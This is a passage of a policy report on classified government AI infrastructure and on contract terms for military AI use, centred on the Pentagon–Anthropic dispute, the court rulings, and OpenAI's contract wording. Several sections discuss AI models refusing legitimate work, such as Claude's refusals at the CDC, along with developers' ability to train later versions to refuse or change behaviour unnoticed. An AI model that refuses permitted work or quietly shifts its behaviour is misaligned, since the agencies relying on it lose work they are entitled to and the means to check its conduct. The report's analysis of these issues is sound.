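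With three sites, the system should keep working if Australia loses one. Australia also gets hardware on its own soil and a platform much like the one its closest intelligence ally uses, which makes sharing with that ally easier. But it relies on a subsidiary whose parent company is subject to American orders.

France chose to own its classified AI supercomputer, Asgard. The defense ministry's AI agency, which has an annual budget of around €300 million, picked HPE and the French telecom company Orange in October 2024 to build it. The ministry opened it in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a fort on the edge of Paris. Asgard has no internet connection, and French citizens with clearances maintain it. The ministry has called it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe.

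The choice of supplier was controversial in France because the French supercomputer maker Atos lost. Asgard runs on American technology, so the ministry can't get replacements for its most important parts from French suppliers. But the ministry can run the machine without a foreign operator, and it has a separate agreement with the French developer Mistral for models.

Britain, Germany and NATO have bought the air-gapped version of Google's cloud. In May 2025 Germany's BWI, the state-owned company that runs the armed forces' computers, ordered two physically separate systems for its own data centers, to be delivered by the end of 2027. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract in September 2025, under which the data will stay in the United Kingdom. That November NATO's communications agency bought it for a training and analysis center in Bydgoszcz, Poland.

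| Program | Owner or operator | Classification | Money | Contract | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Top Secret cloud | Amazon's Australian subsidiary | Top Secret | At least A$2 billion over ten years | July 2024 | Expected in use by 2027 |
| France's Asgard | Defense ministry | Classified | Price unclear | October 2024 | Opened September 2025 |
| German armed forces' cloud | BWI, with Google's technology | Exact level unclear | Not public | May 2025 | Delivery due by end of 2027 |
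| British defense ministry's cloud | Google supplies it; division of work unclear | Exact level unclear | £400 million | September 2025 | Signed; present state unclear |
| NATO's analysis center | NATO agency, with Google's technology | Exact level unclear | "Multi-million-dollar" | November 2025 | Signed; present state unclear |

A flaw in Google's product could expose all three buyers at once, as could a US government order to stop updates. The buyers also benefit from sharing a system, because engineers who learn it in one country can help in another if their clearances allow it. Formally, Germany has the most control of the three, because a state company will operate the machines in its own buildings.

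Of these five, only Asgard is clearly open, and it is the only one built mainly for AI. The others are general clouds that can run AI if the buyer adds enough accelerators. These differences matter when governments compare their progress, and CNAS warns that published totals for sovereign AI mix early plans, signed contracts and money already spent because governments rarely say which is which.

### How long they take to build

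France took about 11 months from choosing its suppliers to opening Asgard on an existing military site. Amazon's first Top Secret region was ready about a year after IBM's legal challenge to the CIA contract failed. Australia allowed about three years for three new data centers, and Germany allowed up to two and a half years for systems in buildings it already has. Four projects are too few for a reliable estimate, but a government that already has a secure building should probably plan on one to two years, and one that has to build on a new site should probably plan on about three.

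Hardware is seldom the slowest part of building a facility. Nvidia's suppliers can deploy some AI factories in as little as 90 days, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Foreign buyers may wait longer for permission to import the chips, and American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

Getting power is often the slowest part of building a very large site. The American Security Project reports that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. An existing site, perhaps even a military base, can usually supply a hall that needs 7 megawatts. Power for Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts is harder to get, which is one more reason to wait for construction before counting them as capacity.

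### The people who keep them running

Staffing costs don't shrink in proportion to the building. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, once holidays and illness are included. If a hall needs ten such posts for guards, system administrators and technicians, it needs 50 cleared people, and two halls need 100. At $250,000 each for pay, benefits and vetting, those 100 people would cost $25 million a year, more than twice as much as the electricity.

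These facilities are hard to staff quickly, even with more money, because workers must qualify for a clearance, know how to run liquid-cooled AI servers and agree to work where they can't bring a phone. Cloud companies, contractors and agencies compete for the same small group. When Microsoft couldn't find people with both the skills and the clearances for less sensitive systems, it ended up using digital escorts who didn't understand the commands they typed. A country the size of Australia has far fewer qualified people to hire than the United States.

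The best argument for a few large shared facilities is that they need fewer cleared staff. Doubling the chips in a hall hardly changes the number of guards, so ten agencies with a small hall each would need several times as many cleared people as they would if they shared one. But sharing also makes need-to-know harder to enforce and the hall a more attractive target. Three shared sites, as in Australia, seem a reasonable compromise for a medium-sized country.

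### Old chips and idle chips

AI hardware becomes outdated faster than the buildings that house it. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 chips, released in 2025, delivered 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100, released in 2022, on one open model, Qwen3.5. Part of the gap comes from a compact number format that the newer chips support. Chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and Venado's accelerators, also struggled to run Kimi K3 for agents at all, partly because engineers had not tuned the software for them.

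Worldwide capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The average unit of computing capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A government that chooses its chips when it signs a three-year construction contract will open its data center with chips that commercial clouds have started to replace.

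A commercial owner can rent out old chips cheaply or sell them. Agencies usually destroy storage that has held Top Secret data, and it may be simpler to scrap a whole server than to prove that every component holds no classified data. Agencies should therefore assume that their used hardware has no resale value.

Peak demand in the example is three times the average, so two-thirds of the capacity goes unused over a full day. A public cloud can sell some of its idle capacity to customers in other time zones, but a Top Secret hall can't take outside work. It can use the capacity for jobs that don't need an immediate answer, such as translating a backlog of intercepted documents. The spare capacity is 200 billion tokens a day, twice what the users consume.

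A company that builds a data center risks losing money if demand never arrives. CoreWeave passed much of that risk on its commercial sites to its supplier, Nvidia. Under a deal initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). No ordinary customer could take over an empty classified hall, so a vendor will want the government to promise a minimum payment. Amazon is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to move their existing work to its cloud. It presents the credits as help with the cost of moving, but it also has a reason to fill buildings it already pays for.

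Demand could also grow too fast. Rough indicators from Epoch AI suggest that global token use is rising about tenfold a year. At that rate, a hall built with twice the capacity it needed on opening day would be full in under four months. Growth inside government will probably be slower, because each new agent and connection needs approval, but no published figures show how much slower.

An agency can reduce both risks by buying the building and the chips separately. Floor space, cable routes and cooling pipes last for decades and are hard to enlarge once the shielding is in place. A ministry could build a hall for 20 megawatts, fill a quarter of it, and buy more chips each year once it knows how people use the first ones. The empty floor would cost far less than chips that go out of date before anyone needs them.

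## Contract terms on permitted uses

An agency that has paid for the data center and the chips still needs the AI developer's permission for its planned uses of the model. Contracts grant that permission in one of two ways. A usage policy allows every use except those the developer lists, while an any-lawful-use clause allows any use the law permits, with no exceptions set by the developer.

The two designs can be similar in practice. By January 2026 the usage policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most military work is far from either prohibited use, so the choice of design matters mainly in borderline cases, when someone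 has to decide whether a new use is allowed.

A procedure for granting exceptions to a usage policy can cause disputes and delays. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy. Even so, an officer with only minutes to act can't wait for a company's approval. A contract could avoid this problem by settling exceptions in advance for whole types of mission.

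### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. The Pentagon had used Claude under restrictions from the start and had praised the model throughout.

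Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Amodei defended the prohibition on autonomous combat by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

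On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. After that, Michael could hardly make an exception for Anthropic without undermining Hegseth, his boss.

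Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also mentioned compelling the company to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that a supplier is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

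Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

Michael's four-page memorandum, which contains the government's whole rationale, was written afterward and is dated the following Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." By then or soon after, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic to ask what the label meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of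 measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with similar wording. Congress assigned challenges under the newer law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts on the same day, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
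|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law enacted around the end of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026, by 2–1 |
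| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The refusal of a contract term caused the exclusion |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government owed it before acting | Notice afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts. She reasoned that arguing openly over contract terms is not covert, and that a company does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists" on them. The government had by then dropped its main technical claims, and its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

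The government had also failed to follow required procedures. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth discussed none in his letters to Congress. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, partly because Michael had finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth announced its result.

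On free speech, the government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any complaint about trust, and supply chain risk came up only after the press reported the dispute. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers but overturned the punishment that accompanied its choice, including the order to contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in statute.

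The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the newer law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and both are Trump appointees. According to the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, whatever their motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

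Anthropic replied that it could not access or switch off a model it had delivered. The majority thought this missed the point, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". An agency that depends on Claude will eventually need a newer version, and Anthropic could train that version to refuse work the company disapproves of.

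This is the majority's best argument. Lin had answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. That partly addresses the fear of secret sabotage, but it doesn't help an agency that rejects a new version and then has to keep running the old one. But every developer trains its own models, so the argument applies equally to all of them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing, which is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. Anthropic differed from its rivals mainly in having put in writing what it would not support. This reading of the law makes a developer easier to designate if it states its limits.

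The majority also rejected the idea that Hegseth should have tried something milder. It held that he was entitled to make "a clean break" and did not have to investigate every way each contractor might be using Claude. The point has some force, since a subcontractor several levels down can be using the model. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules already dealt with troublesome subcontractors, and noted that Michael's memorandum had not raised the problem.

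The majority found that any error in giving notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth denied the company's request for reconsideration on June 3.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the verbs around it in the statute, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so should cover only subversive, deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also pointed out that, under the ruling, whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

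The rulings don't formally conflict, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But under the two rulings together, a secretary can easily get around her decision by using the 2018 law instead of § 3252.

OpenAI has particular reason to worry about the majority's reading because the company keeps control of filters that can block a model's answers, which Claude Gov's monitor can't do. Such filters would seem to "deny" the model's function more directly than a contract clause does. The Pentagon accepted them, so it has no present reason to object, but a future secretary could bring up the statute when the contract comes up for renewal.

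### Where the appeals stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

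Legal commentators have mostly taken Anthropic's side. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take this case too. CCIA, a technology trade association that had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

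In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, but the appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government.

The Justice Department took a fairly narrow view of how far such a label reaches under § 3252. It told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They concern the designation that Lin set aside, so they may not hold under the other law.

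### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But its contract for classified networks starts from a clause allowing any lawful use and then adds limits. OpenAI published the main passages of the contract on February 28 and two more sentences on March 2.

| Wording | What it adds to existing law | Main gap |
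|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | Nothing; this is the basic permission | The Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what is lawful |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require "human control" | Makes breaking the department's policy a breach of contract too | No effect where the rules don't require human control |
| No taking over of other "high-stakes decisions" that need human approval | The same | Lists no such decisions and doesn't mention social credit |
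| Testing of AI in weapons under a directive of January 2023 | May keep the 2023 testing rule in force for OpenAI's models | Covers testing only |
| Handling of private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and named surveillance laws | Almost nothing | Those rules already bind the Pentagon |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information | Very little | Almost any constraint might satisfy it |
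| No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | Nothing | Existing exceptions still apply |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with purchased data (March 2) | Probably a real new limit | Covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance |

OpenAI's weapons clause is narrower than its red line, which rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends out drones for an hour with orders to attack any missile launcher inside a marked area. Senior officials could approve such a weapon under the directive. OpenAI's clause might not apply in that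 case, but Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably would. Cloud-only deployment wouldn't prevent this use if the drones had a working data link.

The March additions do more, because in them the Pentagon accepts that the limit covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired" personal information. American agencies buy personal data, including phone locations, from commercial brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's past phone locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. An official who bought location records and asked a model which Americans had attended a protest might therefore have complied with the February wording.

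The first new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read to mean that the ban covers only what is already illegal. The second sentence makes this reading hard to defend. Buying the data is generally lawful, so under this reading the words about purchases would have almost no effect, and courts prefer readings that give every phrase some effect.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. An analyst investigating a foreign arms dealer will come across Americans who phoned him, even though nobody set out to watch them. Surveillance law calls this incidental collection and allows a lot of it. A model that can search and connect millions of these records makes them far more revealing than they were when the law was written. This was much of Amodei's point.

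OpenAI also says the contract requires the government to follow its current surveillance and weapons policies when using OpenAI's models, even if it later loosens them. The published wording supports this only in part. The weapons directive is the only rule cited with a date, and the sentence that cites it is about testing. The clause on human control refers to what policy "requires", which most naturally means the policy in force at the time of use. The year in "FISA Act of 1978" is part of the name of a law that Congress has amended many times. If the contract meant the 1978 text, it would leave out Section 702, the basis of much of today's foreign surveillance, and the Pentagon can hardly have intended that. A definition in the unpublished part of the contract could still prove OpenAI right.

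Only the two parties can enforce these terms. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke them. It would first have to learn of the breach from filters and cleared staff, whose access to the traffic is not public. It would then have to prove its case from classified facts and withdraw a model that soldiers might be relying on. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it would also have to consider whether the Pentagon would respond by designating it. An American whom the military had wrongly watched could perhaps sue under the Constitution or a surveillance statute, but probably not under a contract they never signed. The Pentagon also plans a working group with developers and cloud companies. OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue, and it has no announced powers.

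OpenAI used its position to help its rival Anthropic. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### Refusals as a restriction on use

Contractual permission is of little use if the model refuses the task. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and the ordinary version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strikes against enemy fighters. An any-lawful-use clause would not help an officer who got the same response. Trained refusals restrict use more effectively than a usage policy because they work on an isolated network and don't depend on anyone reporting violations. They are also less precise, because the model has to infer from the text who is asking and why.

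A version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 included the phrase "minimal refusal rates", which drew a lot of attention. OpenAI says it has "never agreed" to that language, and a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Some evidence suggests that the document was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate page, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then wrote days later that it "was not the final version". An official offered to explain the mix-up but stopped answering questions.

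The denials may well be accurate, since agencies do release the wrong file and both parties risked being contradicted by the real one. But the denials cover only the phrase itself. The redacted passage on refining these models in the February 27 contract could contain a similar requirement in other words, or none at all, and releasing it would show which.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The phrase could also describe a model that no longer refuses legitimate work, such as translating a terrorist's bomb-making notes, but still refuses what the contract forbids. A better contract would distinguish the two, for example by requiring the model to refuse no more than 5 in 1,000 requests from an agreed set of legitimate tasks and at least 990 in 1,000 from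 an agreed set of forbidden ones. The agency could run both tests inside the classified network before accepting each new version. Both sides would then know how the model behaves, and the developer would have less room to change that behavior unnoticed, which was the D.C. Circuit's main worry.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove the head of a software company. The maker of an artillery shell, by comparison, does not get to choose its targets. Private rules would also be hard to manage in a system such as Maven, where one task may involve several companies' products. If each company set its own prohibitions, an officer would have to follow all of them at once, including any that changed with the latest contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting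 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

The problem with an any-lawful-use clause is that the government usually decides for itself, and often in secret, what the law allows. The NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years with the approval of a secret court. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the program, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorized it. A developer with such a clause would have had no grounds to object before that ruling, even if it had known about the program.

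Anthropic argues that a developer knows its model's weaknesses. Amodei wrote to Michael that his proposals came from an understanding of how "these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Aircraft makers similarly set limits on speed and load, and air forces don't regard those limits as political interference.

This argument works much better for weapons than for surveillance. Reliability can be tested, so the two sides could have agreed on a trial that Claude had to pass before the weapons restriction ended. But a better model makes surveillance easier, so the objection to it grows stronger as the technology improves. On surveillance, Anthropic was arguing about what the law ought to be. A company is entitled to that opinion and may decline to sell, but its engineers have no special knowledge of the subject.

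Independent critics have reasons to distrust both sides. Khlaaf worries that companies are making decisions in warfare that belong to the state, both through the targets their models recommend and through the guardrails they choose. A red line in a contract doesn't resolve that concern, because the company can give it up in the next negotiation. Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and CDT in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), have nevertheless sided with Anthropic in court. They can oppose the government's punishment of a company without wanting companies to write the rules.

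A sensible division would have Congress set the limits on surveillance, because these concern citizens' rights and should apply to every model. Contracts should set the limits based on reliability and include tests for them, because these limits depend on the particular model and soon go out of date. Under this division, a developer with moral objections could do little except refuse to sell, and the D.C. Circuit has made refusing riskier for a company whose product the government already uses.

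### Standard clauses and bills

Hegseth's memorandum applies to the Pentagon. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from, proposed its own standard AI clause in March 2026. Under the draft, vendors would grant an irrevocable license to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

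The rule on refusals goes further than an ordinary any-lawful-use clause because it covers the model's behavior as well as the vendor's promises. Anthropic treated Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a fault to fix, but under the GSA's draft they might have been a breach of contract. Developers can reduce unwanted refusals but can't guarantee to eliminate them, and a company that resells someone else's model has even less control. After vendors objected, the GSA extended the comment period into April and seems to have held the clause back from the contract update it was written for. The clause's current status is unclear.

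Some members of Congress instead want to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI by law. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two limits are close to the ones Anthropic refused to give up. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. If it became law, the limits would apply to every developer's contract without renegotiation, because the banned uses would no longer be lawful.

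## Contract terms on custody, updates and continued supply

An agency needs a contract that obliges someone to deliver new versions of a model and fix faults, because permission to use the model doesn't ensure that the agency will still have a good one in three years. It also needs the right to keep running its copy if its relationship with the developer breaks down. The developer wants to know where its weights are and who will pay if someone steals them.

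Most contract terms on custody, updates and continued supply are secret. The best evidence is more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit and has put the documents on its website.

### What the released contracts contain

The documents cover the 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may give them test datasets and brief them on missions, threats and its plans for AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on adversaries' AI tactics.

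The companies also promised "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. These forecasts could help an agency decide whether to install those models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products' risks, and that their forecasts so far have been backed by little evidence. A contract could address part of her objection by requiring checkable forecasts, such as the chance that the next version will fail a named test, and having an outside evaluator grade them.

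OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 is the only released contract for classified networks. It lets the company place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help government staff install and use the system. It also adds a section called "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out that section's entire text.

The heading could refer to OpenAI's filters, to the Pentagon's own supervision or to a procedure for disagreements. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack, and this new section would be a natural place to write that down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting that the government would not force the company to make a model do a task the model had refused, and that OpenAI would control which models it deployed and where. If the contract gives OpenAI that control over deployment, the Pentagon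 can't insist on getting the newest model.

The released Google and xAI documents have no oversight section. This is little evidence about their deals for classified networks, because The Intercept was still waiting for those contracts. The Pentagon also withheld the descriptions of items it added to its purchases over time, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public therefore can't tell whether any developer has promised updates by a certain date or help after termination.

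### How the government buys a model

The 2025 contracts are other transaction agreements, a type that Congress created for research and prototypes. They lie outside the ordinary federal procurement rules, so, as Trope (2026) points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, they don't have to contain any of the standard clauses. This appeals to companies that have never worked for the military, but it also leaves the contract without a rule on any subject the negotiators forget. An agency can start from a template, such as the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, which has sections on intellectual property, disputes and termination. The initial terms are important because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, and the negotiators may carry over terms they wrote for a small trial.

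The public also learns less about these agreements. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that they don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website. The $3.5 million Cyber Command contract was in force on March 2, 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. Hardly anyone outside the government could have checked the announcement against the contract. The two are consistent because Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, though it has long shared a commander with the NSA.

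Ordinary procurement contracts protect the state better. They normally let the government terminate at any time for its own convenience, and the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working until a dispute is resolved. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom include such a requirement. A contractor that stops work also risks a bad entry in the performance records that officials consult before awarding contracts.

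An agency can also get a model through a cloud or software company, as the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir. The agency's rights are then mainly against that company, which can pass on only what the developer has granted. The developer's limits on use also may not apply to the agency. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's own rules prohibited military use, because different policies governed Microsoft's service. The agency and the developer could avoid both problems by signing a short agreement that applies the developer's limits directly and lets the agency take over the subcontract if the middleman fails.

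Finally, the government can try to compel supply. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before its other orders. The act protects the company from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Presidents have used the act for goods such as ventilators and infant formula. In 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

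Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic was a harder case, because the company was willing to supply Claude and objected only to the terms. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without a usage policy, and the government could have replied that it wanted the same model weights. No court had to decide between these arguments.

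Compulsion would work better for existing models than for future ones. A judge can see whether a company has handed over files, but can hardly tell whether its engineers did their best work on the next version. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Compulsion might be enough in an emergency, but an agency couldn't rely on it for years of good updates.

### Where the weights may go

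A custody clause should list the rooms and machines that may hold the weights. Limiting the number of copies is hard because a model in use exists in many copies at once. If each copy needs 16 chips, a hall with 3,500 chips runs about 220 copies. A workable clause would limit the encrypted copies in storage, perhaps to six for two sites (the current version, the previous one and a backup at each), and let the agency decrypt them only on listed hardware.

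The agency would need the developer's consent to move the weights to another building or give a new contractor access to them. In an emergency such as an air raid, it could move them first and tell the developer within a day. The developer would like to inspect the site, but an agency won't want a company's employees looking around. An inspector who has a security clearance and is trusted by both sides could count the copies of the weights and report only whether the number was right.

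There is no public example of such a clause for a classified site. OpenAI's terms for ordinary government purchases forbid customers from reverse engineering its services or, with some exceptions, using their output to develop competing models. Those rules suit a customer that reaches the model over the internet, but they don't deal with one that has the weights at its own site.

### New versions within 30 days

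In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use "within 30 days of public release". He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

This order binds Pentagon officials, so a developer has to meet its deadline only if a contract requires it. The countdown starts only when a model becomes public, so a developer could hold a model back for months without missing the deadline. Mythos, which Anthropic first offered only to selected organizations, might not have started the countdown.

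Approving new models within 30 days is a goal worth pursuing. If a developer released a model every four months, an agency's model would then be between one and five months old, five months newer than if approval took six months. The slow arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil suggests that the Pentagon is far from approving models that quickly.

A contract could divide the 30 days, giving the developer 10 to deliver the government version and the agency 20 to test and install it. Twenty days is very short for a serious evaluation. In comments to DefenseScoop that the AI Now Institute published, Khlaaf said testing normally takes significantly longer than the 2025 contracts allowed, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Hegseth accepts this risk in his strategy, which states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

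The two sides could reduce the conflict between speed and safety by starting the evaluation earlier. If the developer gave cleared evaluators a near-final version 60 days before release, the evaluators would have about 80 days in all and could still meet the deadline. The developer would then have to trust the agency with an unreleased product, and would also want a clause barring the agency from delaying the public release.

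### Testing a new version and going back to the old one

The contract should specify how much worse a new version must perform than the old one before the agency can refuse it. Suppose evaluators give both versions the same 2,000 tasks. The new one fails 60 tasks that the old one passed and passes 40 that the old one failed, a net loss of 20 tasks, or one percentage point. If the two versions were equally good, the 100 tasks on which they differed would split roughly 50–50, with a standard deviation of 5 tasks. A 60–40 split is two standard deviations from even, which is about the weakest result that should justify a refusal.

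The agency could then keep the old version and withhold part of the annual fee until the developer supplied a better one. A developer will accept this more readily if both sides agree in advance on the types of task. The agency should keep the test questions secret, because otherwise the developer could train the model on them.

A new version that passes testing may still cause trouble in daily use, so the agency needs the right to switch back without asking anyone, and should keep the previous version ready to run for at least 90 days. The developer might object if it had replaced that version because of a dangerous fault. An official could then accept the risk in writing, and the developer would not be liable for what followed. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it, but no public contract sets a pass mark or a period for switching back.

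### Logs, incidents and engineers on site

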